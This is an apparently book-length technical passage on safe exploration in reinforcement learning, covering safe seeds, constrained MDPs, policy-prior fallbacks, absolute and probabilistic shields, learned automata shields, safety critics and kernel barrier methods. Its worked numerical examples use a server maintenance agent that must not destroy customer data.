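2. Find the most informative exploration policy for which the overall bound is still at least δ.

Suppose the agent's only way home is a single move, which is possible in 80 per cent of the environments it considers. In the others, the agent stays where it is. The penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the lower bound v satisfies:

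v = 0.8 − 0.32 + 0.2v, so v = 0.6

The true chance of failure is 0.2, but the calculation gives 0.4. The agent never overestimates its chance of getting home, but it may reject trips that are safe enough.

In a simulation of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, the cautious agents learned more than an unrestricted one, which soon got stuck in a crater. The table gives the reduction in uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, after 15,000 steps and the average planning time per step.

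| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The agent could not explore at all if it had to be certain of returning. Even requiring a 0.98 probability of return is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the agent replans after every step and resets the point it must be able to return to as its current position. Turchetta and colleagues note that such a guarantee applies to each step separately. If 50 successive plans each carried an independent 2 per cent risk of failure, the chance of avoiding every failure would be about 36 per cent.

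The starting belief serves as both the seed and the smoothness assumption. In the Mars experiment, it came from satellite measurements of height. If a belief assigns too little probability to the agent's actual environment, the calculated chance of returning can be far too high. A more cautious way to use such a belief is to choose actions by their worst plausible result, a Bayesian form of pessimism discussed later.

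### Starting from a safe policy

A seed can also be a complete policy, such as a maintenance routine that the company has used for years. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that start with such a policy. A constrained MDP has a cost as well as the usual reward, and it limits the expected total cost in each episode. The agent does not know the transition probabilities, the rewards or the costs.

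Suppose an episode is one day, divided into 24 hourly steps, and each hour of outage costs 1. The company allows an average of 2 hours of outage a day, and its existing routine causes an average of 1. This routine is strictly safe because its expected cost is below the limit. The algorithm, OptPess-LP, receives both the routine and its expected cost.

At first the agent only repeats the routine and collects data. It estimates the cost of each policy pessimistically by adding an allowance for uncertainty, which shrinks as it collects more data. Once its pessimistic estimate for the routine falls below 1.5, halfway between the known cost and the limit, it starts to consider alternatives. From then on it chooses the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most 2.

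Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses stays within the limit on expected cost. Regret still grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. If the existing routine caused 1.9 hours of outage instead of 1, the safety margin would be ten times smaller. The main term of the regret bound would then be ten times larger, and the bound on the number of days spent repeating the routine a hundred times larger.

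These bounds can be enormous. For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the number of days spent on the routine is at most of the order of:

H⁴ × S³ × A ÷ (limit − routine's cost)²

This form holds for a margin of 1 or less and omits constants and logarithms. With 10 states, 5 actions and 24 steps, it comes to about 1.7 billion days. An agent might learn much faster than this worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

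"Zero violation" also means only that the expected cost stays within the limit. The agent could cause a 24-hour outage on one day in 23, chosen at random, and follow the normal routine on the other days. The expected cost would be exactly 2 hours a day. If an outage could destroy the only copy of the customer data, such a limit would give little protection. The proof also assumes that every episode starts afresh.

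In a second case, the agent knows that a strictly safe policy exists and how many outages it would cause, but not what the policy is. Liu and colleagues show that the total violation can then stay below a constant, no matter how many episodes follow. Their algorithm penalizes outages and increases the penalty when it estimates too many of them. It also starts with a stricter limit and relaxes it as it learns.

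In this case the agent exceeds the limit in early episodes, and later episodes below the limit offset the excess. Ten days with an expected 4 hours of outage would exceed the limit by 20 hours in total. Twenty days at 1 hour would then bring the recorded violation back to zero, although customers would still have had the earlier outages. Knowing an actual safe policy lets the agent avoid these early violations. But if the company has underestimated the expected outage time under its routine, and the true figure is above the limit, the agent exceeds the limit from the first day.

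### When the seed teaches nothing

Some safe starting points reveal nothing about any other action. Sridharan and Yoo (2024) prove in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* that this can make learning impossible. In their setting, the agent chooses an action in each round and must, with high probability, satisfy an unknown safety constraint in every round. Its actions do not change the state of the environment.

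Their result concerns a set of safe actions with two properties. Even if the agent knew exactly how safe every action in the set was, it could not certify any action outside it. And every action in the set is worse than the best safe action by at least some amount c. An agent that stays safe can then never leave the set, so over T rounds:

Regret ≥ c × T

The two storage volumes from the first example show why. Leaving both alone is safe, but the agent learns nothing about which one to delete. It gives up 0.1 of reward each day, which is the value of c, and neither more time nor a better algorithm would change this.

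A larger seed helps only if it is informative. Sridharan and Yoo give an example in which an action is a list of numbers and the hidden constraint is a weighted sum of them, much like the hidden rule in a masked MDP. If the only known safe action is to set every number to zero, the sum is zero whatever the weights are, and the agent learns nothing. If it may also try small amounts in every direction, it can estimate the weights and gradually move further out. For linear losses, regret then grows roughly as:

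(d/b) × √T

Here d is the number of unknown weights and b is the radius of the known safe region. Halving the radius doubles this bound. Deleting a storage volume has no small-scale version, but the agent might have another safe source of information, such as the log of recent writes.

Their impossibility result depends on requiring safety in every round. If the constraint only has to hold on average in the long run, the agent can try actions that might be safe and learn from the violations. Sridharan and Yoo show that the average regret per round and the average violation can then both shrink towards zero under standard assumptions.

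### Falling back on a prior policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a safe policy as both a starting point and a fallback during learning. The policy may come from a simulator or from recorded data, and it can be slow or inefficient as long as it is safe. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, learns a model of the environment from experience and uses it to look for a better policy.

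Before each step, the agent estimates the episode's total cost if it takes a proposed action and then follows the prior policy to the end. The total is the cost already incurred plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, which includes a penalty wherever the learned model's predictions are uncertain. The agent takes the proposed action only if the total is below the budget. Otherwise, it takes the prior policy's action.

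For example, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 4. If the pessimistic estimate for its next action is 5, the total is 9 and the agent takes the action. Later, when its total cost has reached 6, another action with an estimate of 5 would bring the total to 11, so the prior policy takes over. The actual calculation also gives less weight to later costs. This check resembles a shield, the subject of the next section, but its replacement action comes from a policy prepared in advance.

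The agent can try unsafe behaviour inside its learned model without causing real damage. A simulated run ends when the prior policy would have to take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid handing over to the prior policy when it can safely do better itself. It also receives a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain, so that it collects useful data.

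Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
- The environment's dynamics, rewards and costs have known slope limits, and the dynamics also satisfy a known limit on the same kind of norm that SafeOpt requires.
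- The true environment always stays within the range that the learned model considers plausible.
- The prior policy meets the cost limit in every environment that is plausible at the start.

In the main experiments, SOOPER started from prior policies trained in simulators whose dynamics differed from those of the test environment. It stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks. On each task, it performed at least as well as any other method that stayed within the limit. In another test, the prior policy came from 2 million recorded steps of a simulated navigation task, and SOOPER again improved on it without exceeding the limit. It also learned to balance a pole using only small greyscale images.

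The researchers then used SOOPER to train a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car received 60 commands a second, and delays in its controls and position measurements made the task harder. Its prior policy came from a physics simulator. After training, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of the prior policy, and it met the cost limit throughout. The experiment was repeated with five random seeds (different random starting conditions for the program, unrelated to safe seeds). Five successes are encouraging but cannot rule out occasional failures. Even if one training run in ten broke the limit, there would be a 59 per cent chance that all five runs met it.

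The experiments do not fully meet the proof's assumptions. The practical version of SOOPER estimates uncertainty from how much a group of neural networks disagree. If all the networks make the same mistake, the agent may underestimate its uncertainty and fall back on the prior policy too late. An error in the prior policy would be worse, since the agent relies on that policy whenever it judges its own choice too risky. A simulator that leaves out an important danger could produce a prior policy that is unsafe from the first episode.

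SOOPER also limits the expected cost of an episode, but not the chance of entering a particular state, and it needs a reset after each episode. Wendl and colleagues describe two problems as open: guaranteeing with high probability that the agent avoids particular states, and learning in a single run without resets. The maintenance agent would need both abilities if one mistake could permanently destroy the customer data.

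## How does a shield work when the environment is only partly known?

SOOPER needs a complete safe policy to fall back on. A shield, which checks each action the agent proposes, instead needs a list of dangerous states and a description of where each action can lead. The agent can use almost any learning algorithm. The strength of the safety guarantee depends on how complete and accurate the description is.

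### Working backwards from danger

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields into reinforcement learning. They give the example of a car heading towards a cliff. Braking at the edge is too late, so the shield has to slow the car while it can still stop. The shield must therefore recognise both the dangerous states and every state from which the agent might be unable to avoid them.

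Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to find these states. They treat the problem as a game in which the agent chooses an action and an opponent then chooses the worst result that could follow. The calculation works backwards:

1. Start a list with the dangerous states.
2. Add every state in which all the available actions could lead to a state on the list.
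3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to add.

In any state not on the finished list, the agent has at least one action that cannot lead to a listed state. The shield allows only such actions, so an agent that starts in an unlisted state never enters a listed one.

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, use the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never become full or empty. While the valve is open, the water rises by at most 2 litres per step. While it is closed, the water never rises. To protect the hardware, the controller must wait three steps between changes to the valve. Working backwards from a full tank gives these limits:

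| Steps the valve must stay open | Highest safe level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 litres |
| 1 | 97 litres |
| 2 | 95 litres |
| 3 | 93 litres |

The shield therefore stops the controller from opening the valve at 94 litres, although the tank could not fill up until three steps later.

This calculation uses the possible changes in the water level but not their odds. The resulting shield is absolute, meaning it blocks an action if there is any chance that safety will become impossible to maintain. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the description of the environment can be coarse, as long as it covers everything the real environment can do. If the engineers overlooked a pipe that sometimes adds a third litre, the limits in the table would be too high.

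An absolute shield needs no training data, so it can protect the maintenance agent from the first step, though it would block both deletions in the storage-volume example.

### Allowing a small risk

Like the strict rule for discarding clean-up scripts, an absolute shield might block nearly every command on a real server. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if its risk is below a chosen limit. Koenighofer and colleagues define this risk as the chance of reaching a dangerous state within h steps if the agent behaves as safely as possible after the action:

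risk(s, a, h) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [smallest risk(s′, a′, h − 1) over actions a′]

The risk is 1 if s′ is dangerous and 0 if the h steps have passed without danger. The number of steps must be finite because even a rare fault becomes almost certain eventually. For instance, a fault with a 1 in 10,000 chance per step is almost sure to occur within 100,000 steps.

In a simulation by Koenighofer and colleagues, a drone delivered packages among buildings, with a 5 per cent chance that the wind would push it off course. Their shields looked 20 steps ahead. With a risk limit of 3 or 5 per cent, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield. It also did better than with a limit of zero, which forced it to fly all the way around a building.

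An early version of this idea, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), blocks an action if it is too much riskier than the safest one available. Neither rule limits the total risk. Suppose the company allows a 10 per cent chance of data loss over four restarts. A quick restart loses the data 6 per cent of the time, and a slow one never does. The shield allows the first quick restart because the agent could use slow ones from then on. It allows the second, third and fourth for the same reason, and together the four restarts carry a 22 per cent risk of data loss.

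The shield could keep a record of the risks already taken, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that this cannot fully solve the problem. Their proof uses a small example, which translates to servers as follows. A scheduler sends the agent to server 1 or server 2 with equal probability. On each server, the agent can use a harmless command or one that always destroys the data. The company accepts a 50 per cent chance of losing the data. (This limit is absurdly high, but the proof covers every limit strictly between 0 and 1.)

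A policy that uses the destructive command on only one of the two servers stays within the limit, but a policy that uses it on both is certain to destroy the data. When the agent proposes the command on server 1, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on server 2. Allowing the command on both servers breaks the limit, and blocking it on either one interferes with an acceptable policy. Therefore, no shield of this kind can both guarantee the limit and allow every policy that stays within it.

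*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making the agent specify in advance where it will take risks. Before the scheduler chooses a server, the agent might assign a risk of 100 per cent to server 1 and zero to server 2, an average of 50 per cent. The shield then holds the agent to those figures. An earlier method, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), also gives strict guarantees, but it requires knowing the probability of every transition that affects safety.

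### Estimating the odds while the agent learns

Engineers often know what an action might do without knowing how likely each result is. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study this case. Their shield starts with a list of dangerous states and the transition graph, and it estimates the odds from the agent's experience:

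1. Count how often each action in each state has led to each possible result.
2. Use the counts to calculate a range for each transition probability.
3. Compute a shield from these ranges.
4. Let the agent act and learn for 1,000 episodes while the counting continues.
5. Return to step 2.

An interval MDP is an MDP with ranges in place of exact probabilities. To calculate the risk of an action, the shield can assume either the worst or the best odds within the ranges. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, an action has a risk of between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent. A pessimistic shield, which they call "robust", assumes 30 per cent and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield assumes 10 per cent and allows it.

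When an action has several possible results, the assumed probabilities must still add up to 100 per cent. Suppose the maintenance agent wants to compact the database:

| Result | Range | Later risk of data loss | Worst odds | Best odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 60–80% | 0 | 60% | 80% |
| Damaged index | 10–30% | 50% | 25% | 15% |
| Data lost | 5–15% | 100% | 15% | 5% |

The worst odds give a risk of 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 27.5 per cent, and the best odds give 12.5 per cent. The damaged index cannot have its maximum probability of 30 per cent in the worst case, because the probabilities would then add up to more than 100 per cent.

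In the main experiments, the shield allowed an action if the agent had at least a 95 per cent chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action qualified, the shield allowed every action within one percentage point of the safest. It kept no record of past risk, so the 5 per cent limit did not apply to the total risk of an episode.

### How many tries an estimate needs

One way to calculate the ranges is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. To estimate one probability to within w, with a chance of at most δ of being wrong, it is enough to have:

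Number of tries = ln(2/δ) ÷ (2w²)

For a precision of one percentage point and 95 per cent confidence, w is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The formula gives 3.689 ÷ 0.0002, or about 18,400 tries. A precision of ten percentage points requires only 185 tries, because the number of tries is inversely proportional to w².

Suppose the agent has compacted a test database 185 times and lost the data 37 times, or 20 per cent of the time. The range is 10 to 30 per cent, as in the example above. Narrowing it to 19 to 21 per cent would take about 18,400 tries and destroy roughly 3,700 copies of the data.

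These figures are for a single probability. If the environment has 1,000 uncertain transitions and all the ranges must be correct at once with 95 per cent confidence, δ for each range falls to 0.00005. Estimating each probability to within one percentage point then takes about 53,000 tries of each action in each state.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more tries than necessary when the event is rare. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which account for the observed frequency. With these, 368 tries without a failure are enough to bound the failure probability below 1 per cent at the same confidence level. This would help with a command that hardly ever fails, though 368 tries is still a lot if one failure would destroy the only copy of the data.

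By default, Brorholt and colleagues use a method that narrows the ranges faster but has no such statistical guarantee. It starts with an assumed range and gives it the weight of 5 to 10 observations. If the starting range were 10 to 90 per cent, the 185 tries above would narrow it to about 19.5 to 23.6 per cent. That range is too narrow, because an observed frequency based on 185 tries is typically off by about three percentage points. The faster method makes the shield usable sooner, but the ranges it relies on may not contain the true odds.

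### What happened in the experiments

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations in five simulated environments and ran each one 100 times. They compared their adaptive shield with a shield given the true probabilities and with an unshielded agent that received penalties for safety violations. In most of the environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the one given the true probabilities.

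The unshielded agent was much less safe in some environments. In one called "gravity", the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. After training without a shield, it had a 99.2 per cent chance of crashing in each episode, because frequent rewards outweighed the penalty. The shield with full knowledge reduced this chance to 4.5 per cent, but also lowered the average reward from 30.4 to 19.9. With the default adaptive shield, the chance of crashing was about 4 per cent and the reward was 8.3. The adaptive shield was therefore about as safe here as the shield with full knowledge, but the agent earned less than half as much reward because the odds were unknown.

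The result also depends on how far ahead the shield looks. In the "crossroads" environment, the agent chooses between two roads and follows one for 100 steps. One is safe, and the other pays more but may lead to an unsafe state. The table shows how the final policies performed:

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
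|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead gave no more protection than one that looked only 6 steps ahead. The 75-step shield allowed the riskier road, so it must have estimated the danger over those steps at no more than 5 per cent, and most of the risk apparently lay further along. A shield that looked 100 steps ahead detected the danger, and the agent took the safe road. This dependence on the horizon is a serious weakness for a live system, where nobody may know how long an action takes to cause harm. If the agent deletes the last backup and the company doesn't need it until a year later, a shield with a short horizon would not detect the loss unless the engineers had listed "no backup" as a dangerous state.

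Pessimism did not always make the final policy safer. In the "aircraft" environment, the agent has to keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. With the default pessimistic shield, 8.3 per cent of episodes under the final policy were unsafe, although the shield's limit was 5 per cent. Most of the time, no action met the limit, so the shield fell back on the actions that looked safest.

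Brorholt and colleagues attribute the result to the agent's uneven experience. Suppose the agent has flown one route often, and its estimated risk is 7 to 9 per cent. Another route has a true risk of 2 per cent, but the agent has hardly tried it, so the estimated range is 0 to 40 per cent. A pessimistic shield compares the upper ends of the ranges, 9 and 40 per cent, and keeps the agent on the worse route. An optimistic shield compares the lower ends, 7 and 0 per cent, and lets the agent try the better one.

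Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. When the researchers updated it every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the share of unsafe aircraft episodes rose from 7.0 to 12.9 per cent. In the gravity environment, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 8.2 per cent to zero, but the average reward also fell, from 12.9 to −2.3.

### When caution prevents learning

The aircraft result is an example of a more general problem. If the agent has never tried an action, the range for its risk may run from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. A pessimistic shield treats such an action like one that has often caused harm, and blocks it if a safer one is available. The agent then collects no data on the blocked action, so the range never narrows and the shield keeps blocking the action even if it is harmless.

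If every action is equally unfamiliar, the shield may instead block nothing. No action meets the limit, so the shield falls back to allowing every action that looks about as safe as the best one, which includes all of them if they look equally bad. Brorholt and colleagues report that the pessimistic shield relied mainly on this fallback during the first 1,000 episodes, before its first update.

The researchers let random exploration bypass the shield to collect the missing data. On 5 per cent of steps, the agent picks at random from all actions, including those the shield would block. When they restricted exploration to permitted actions, the agent stopped trying anything new after the shield had found an acceptable route. This made little difference to the reward in some environments, but in the gravity environment and one other it kept the agent from finding better routes.

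Because of the bypass, the agent is no longer strictly safe during learning. Suppose the maintenance agent has ten possible commands in every state, and one of them destroys the customer data. Random exploration picks that command with a probability of 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 per cent, on each step. The chance of losing the data is then about 39 per cent within 100 steps and over 99 per cent within 1,000, even if the shield would always have blocked the command.

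It is also a slow way to collect data. If the shield blocks a harmless command, the agent tries that command on only one in 200 visits to the state, so it would need about 37,000 visits to collect the 185 tries that give a precision of ten percentage points. Brorholt and colleagues suggest directing exploration towards actions with little data, which would reduce the number of visits but not the danger of each try. They also suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it later, which would put most of the risk at the beginning.

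An engineer who has the transition graph could instead combine the two kinds of shield. An absolute shield would cover unacceptable losses, and random exploration would never bypass it. The adaptive shield would handle recoverable faults, such as a restart that takes too long. The agent could then learn how likely those faults are without risking the customer data. But it would still never delete either storage volume, because data on other actions would not remove the possible loss from the graph.

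### Collecting the data beforehand

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues try every action in every state in a simulator, so that the dangerous tries happen outside the real environment. They then calculate the ranges and build the shield before the agent starts to learn. If all the ranges contain the true odds, which happens with at least a chosen probability, every policy the shield allows stays within the limit on total risk. The agent needs no bypass because the shield is already based on data for every action.

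Their experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the required safety level, so the agent could not start. With more samples, the shields became less restrictive and the rewards rose. Shields based on single estimates instead of ranges needed less data, but some broke the safety limit. The safety claim depends mainly on the proof, because the researchers measured safety on only 15 episodes at a time, too few to detect small risks. A policy that fails in 5 per cent of episodes has a 46 per cent chance of completing 15 without a failure.

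Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' method can also work without a transition graph, but they then assume a known minimum probability for every possible transition. Without that minimum, clean tries cannot rule out a rare result, as with the clean-up scripts. If the minimum is 1 per cent and a command has had the same result 368 times in a row, the agent can rule out any other result with the confidence used above. If the minimum is 0.1 per cent, it needs about 3,700 such tries.

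This assumption is hard to justify for software. A command may work every day except the day a certificate expires, or on every volume except one with an unusual name. If the engineers set the minimum too high, the shield may treat such a rare result as impossible. If a simulator leaves the result out, the agent won't find it by taking more samples.

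## Can a shield be learned from experience alone?

An agent without a transition graph or a simulator can still build a shield from its own record of actions and results. In simulations, such shields have often roughly halved the number of harmful episodes. But the agent usually has to cause some harm first. Some of these methods also require engineers to specify which observations count as dangerous.

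### Learning an automaton from recorded runs

A finite automaton is a diagram of states and arrows, in which each arrow shows the result of an action. Waga and colleagues developed dynamic shielding, which learns an automaton while the agent trains and uses it in place of a description written by engineers:

1. Record every run as a sequence of actions and observations.
2. Arrange the runs in a tree, so that runs with the same beginning share a branch.
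3. Merge two points in the tree if the records suggest that the same actions have the same results from both.
4. Compute a shield by working backwards from the dangerous observations, as in the previous section.
5. Let the agent continue under this shield, and repeat the process with the new records.

Merging lets the shield block an action in a situation where the agent hasn't yet tried it. Suppose the maintenance agent practises on a test server. In one run it stops the database, deletes the log and finds that the database won't restart. In other runs it takes a snapshot before stopping the database. If everything else the agent has tried gives the same results with and without the snapshot, the algorithm merges the two situations. The shield then blocks deleting the log in both, although the agent has tried it in only one.

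A merge can also be wrong. If the snapshot would have made the deletion harmless, the shield blocks a useful action. The standard algorithm merges any two points unless the records contradict it, so it makes many such errors when records are few. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two points only if they share a sufficiently long sequence of recorded actions and results.

The shield treats an untried action as safe unless a merge links it to a recorded harm, so that the agent can keep exploring. It provably prevents all violations once the automaton reproduces everything the real system can do, but the agent may cause a great deal of harm before then.

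The method also assumes that an action and the observable events around it fully determine the result. This assumption fails for the two storage volumes. Deleting volume A may free disk space on one server and destroy the customer data on another that looks identical, and the automaton cannot represent both results.

Waga and colleagues tested dynamic shielding in seven simulated environments, with 30 training runs in each. They compared it with an ordinary learner and with safe padding, an earlier method that keeps the agent away from known dangers but does not merge similar situations. Dynamic shielding led to the fewest harmful episodes in every environment, though the improvement varied widely. In a racing game, the car spun off the road in an average of roughly 41 episodes, compared with 180 for the ordinary learner. In a small grid shared with another robot, harmful episodes fell only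 from 6,996 to 5,623. The final policies in the grid avoided collisions in 73 per cent of test episodes, compared with 80 per cent for the ordinary learner, probably because the shield had wrongly merged some situations and blocked useful exploration.

### Adding probabilities to the automaton

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) allows actions to have random results. Its algorithm merges two points if the observations that follow them have similar frequencies, which produces an MDP with estimated probabilities. It builds a new probabilistic shield after every 1,000 episodes.

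The initial shield allows every action. During training, the shield treats an untried action as leaving the agent as safe as it was before. After training, it treats any action still untried as a violation. The agent can therefore explore while it learns, and the final shield restricts it to actions it has already tried.

Tappler and colleagues tested the method in 24 grids with pits and slippery tiles, comparing it with an unshielded learner over 30,000 training episodes. In one medium-sized grid, both agents kept falling into pits at first. The shielded agent began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and the unshielded one took about twice as long. In another group of grids, where the pits were further from the best routes, the shield made hardly any difference. The researchers show the violations only in graphs, but the episode counts suggest that the shielded agent fell into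 pits thousands of times before the shield helped much.

Engineers had also specified in advance that falling into a pit was a violation, and the shield could observe whether any neighbouring tile had a pit, so it mainly had to learn how the agent slipped. The maintenance agent has no comparable way to detect customer data on an encrypted volume.

Tappler and colleagues call their approach model-free because nobody supplies a model. Brorholt and colleagues use a model-free algorithm for the agent in their similar method, but they classify the method as model-based because its shield relies on a learned MDP. By that standard, both automaton methods are model-based.

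### Separating safe actions from unsafe ones

A shield can also classify actions without predicting where they lead. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, present such a method, called ADVICE, which they published in its final form in 2025. Its only danger signal is a failure that ends the episode, such as a collision:

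1. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes without a shield.
2. The program labels an action as unsafe if it led directly to a failure. It labels an action as safe if it completed all or part of the task, or if it was the first action of an episode. All other actions remain unlabelled.
3. A neural network learns to convert each pair of state and action into two numbers, so that pairs with the same label lie close together and pairs with different labels lie far apart.
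4. When the agent proposes an action, the shield finds the five nearest labelled examples. By default, it allows the action if at least four of them are safe.
5. Otherwise, the shield tests a range of alternatives and chooses the one with the highest expected reward among those that pass. If none passes, the original action goes ahead.

The shield does not intervene when every option looks dangerous. This seems a poor choice for a live system, where stopping or taking the least risky action would often be better.

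Bethell and colleagues tested ADVICE on a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles in several tasks. They compared it with an unshielded learner and four safety methods, and repeated each experiment five times. ADVICE led to about half as many violations as the other methods. But in one task, where the goal and obstacles moved to random positions in every episode, the shielded car still had 50 to 58 violations per 1,000 episodes.

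The main comparison also starts after the first 1,000 episodes. If the shield halved the crash rate in that task, collecting the data would have involved roughly another 100 crashes. Bethell and colleagues report that ADVICE still had fewer crashes overall than a method that penalised collisions from the first episode. When they activated the shield earlier, the car crashed less often while collecting data but more often afterwards.

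Another method stored every pair of state and action that had led to failure, and blocked later pairs that were very close to a stored one. It never blocked an action in any of the tasks. The car's state had about 32 sensor readings, and the car never came close enough to a recorded combination. A shield for such an environment has to generalise from similar situations.

A shield trained in one environment can sometimes help in another. Bethell and colleagues trained ADVICE with randomly placed obstacles, then used it where the obstacles formed a wall. ADVICE reduced violations by more than half over 1,000 episodes. A company could let the maintenance agent crash a thousand test databases before it worked on a live one. The shield would protect the live database only against dangers similar to those in the test databases.

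ADVICE can fail badly in unfamiliar states, because every action has five nearest examples, however distant they are. If the agent has never deleted an encrypted volume, the shield might compare that deletion with five harmless deletions of temporary files and allow it. Bethell and colleagues do derive a limit on the chance of a wrong classification:

Chance of a wrong classification ≤ exp(−gap² ÷ (2 × noise²))

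The gap is the distance between the safe and unsafe groups, and the noise is the random error in a new example's position. If the gap is three times the noise, the limit is about 1 per cent. But the derivation assumes the new example belongs to one of the learned groups, so the limit may not hold for a new kind of danger.

ADVICE can also mislabel actions whose harm is delayed. Suppose the agent begins an episode by scheduling a deletion that nobody can cancel, waits, and then loses the database. ADVICE labels the scheduling as safe because it was the first action, and labels the final wait as unsafe. More episodes of this kind would reinforce the mistake.

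ADVICE is model-free in both senses because it never estimates where an action leads. Other classifiers, covered in a later section, learn from people's interventions instead of failures.

### Estimating the danger ahead

A safety critic estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure. Like the barrier function described earlier, it can trace a failure back to the decisions that caused it, but it gives a probability instead of a yes-or-no mark. Like ADVICE, it is model-free in both senses.

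A critic may underestimate the risk of actions the agent has seldom tried. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this by training the critic to overestimate danger. The training raises the estimates for actions the current policy favours and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. The increase is therefore largest for actions the agent is likely to choose but has seldom taken.

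Before each step, the agent samples up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one with an estimated risk below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the least risky action in the sample. The threshold depends on the agent's recent results:

Threshold = (1 − γ) × (allowed failure rate − recent failure rate)

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives less weight to distant events. If the company allows failures in 10 per cent of episodes and the recent failure rate is 4 per cent, a γ of 0.99 gives a threshold of 0.0006. If the recent rate rises above 10 per cent, the threshold becomes negative and no action can pass, so the agent takes the least risky one it has sampled.

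An agent that learns purely from its own actions has only one danger signal, which is whether a failure has occurred. Bharadhwaj and colleagues state that such an agent must therefore fail a few times. In five simulated robot tasks, their method reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods.

In experiments by Bethell and colleagues, a conservative critic reduced violations only slightly, which they attribute to the small number of failures available for training. The comparison may also have disadvantaged the critic, because they gave cost-based methods a signal of 0.2 for each collision, while the original critic uses a signal of 1.

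Recovery RL, another method from 2020, adds a separate policy for getting out of danger. This policy takes over when the critic's risk estimate is too high. The critic first trains on recorded violations, which someone has to collect before the agent starts.

A shield can also estimate risk by simulating what might happen next, as in Goodall and Belardinelli's *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). As Brorholt and colleagues describe it, this method learns a model of the environment from experience and uses it to simulate future trajectories. If the database crashed in 7 of 100 simulations, for example, the estimated risk would be 7 per cent. The shield is therefore model-based, and it can predict combinations of events that the agent has never experienced. But if the recorded data contain no database crashes, the learned model may never produce one, however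 many simulations are run.

### Learning a barrier from similar experience

A more recent method also calculates a limit on the remaining risk. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each state a score that is low at the start and high in dangerous states. If the average score rises only slowly from one step to the next, the agent is unlikely to reach a dangerous state soon:

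Chance of danger within T steps ≤ (starting score + T × largest average rise) ÷ lowest dangerous score

Suppose the starting score is 0.05, every dangerous state scores at least 1, and the average rise is at most 0.0005 per step. The chance of reaching a dangerous state is then at most 10 per cent within 100 steps and 55 per cent within 1,000. At 1,900 steps this upper bound reaches 100 per cent and is no longer informative, which is a drawback for an agent that runs for months.

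Engineers specify the dangerous states, but the agent does not know how its actions change the state. The algorithm, called KBSE, works as follows:

1. Record the agent's transitions, and label each visited state as safe or dangerous.
2. Fit the score to these labels, using a kernel to measure how similar two states are.
3. Estimate the average rise in score after each action from recorded transitions that began in similar states with similar actions.
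4. If a proposed action looks unsafe, fit a simple linear model to the latest transitions and use it to find the closest action that should keep the next state's score within the limit.

The agent's learning algorithm is model-free, but the last step corrects its actions with a small model of local behaviour. KBSE therefore builds a model for its shield, though one much simpler than a full MDP.

This method may also mistake unfamiliar states for safe ones. It treats low scores as safe, and the score is a sum of bumps centred on recorded states, so it falls towards zero far from all of them. The method includes a margin for estimation error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, but the margin is no larger where the agent has little data.

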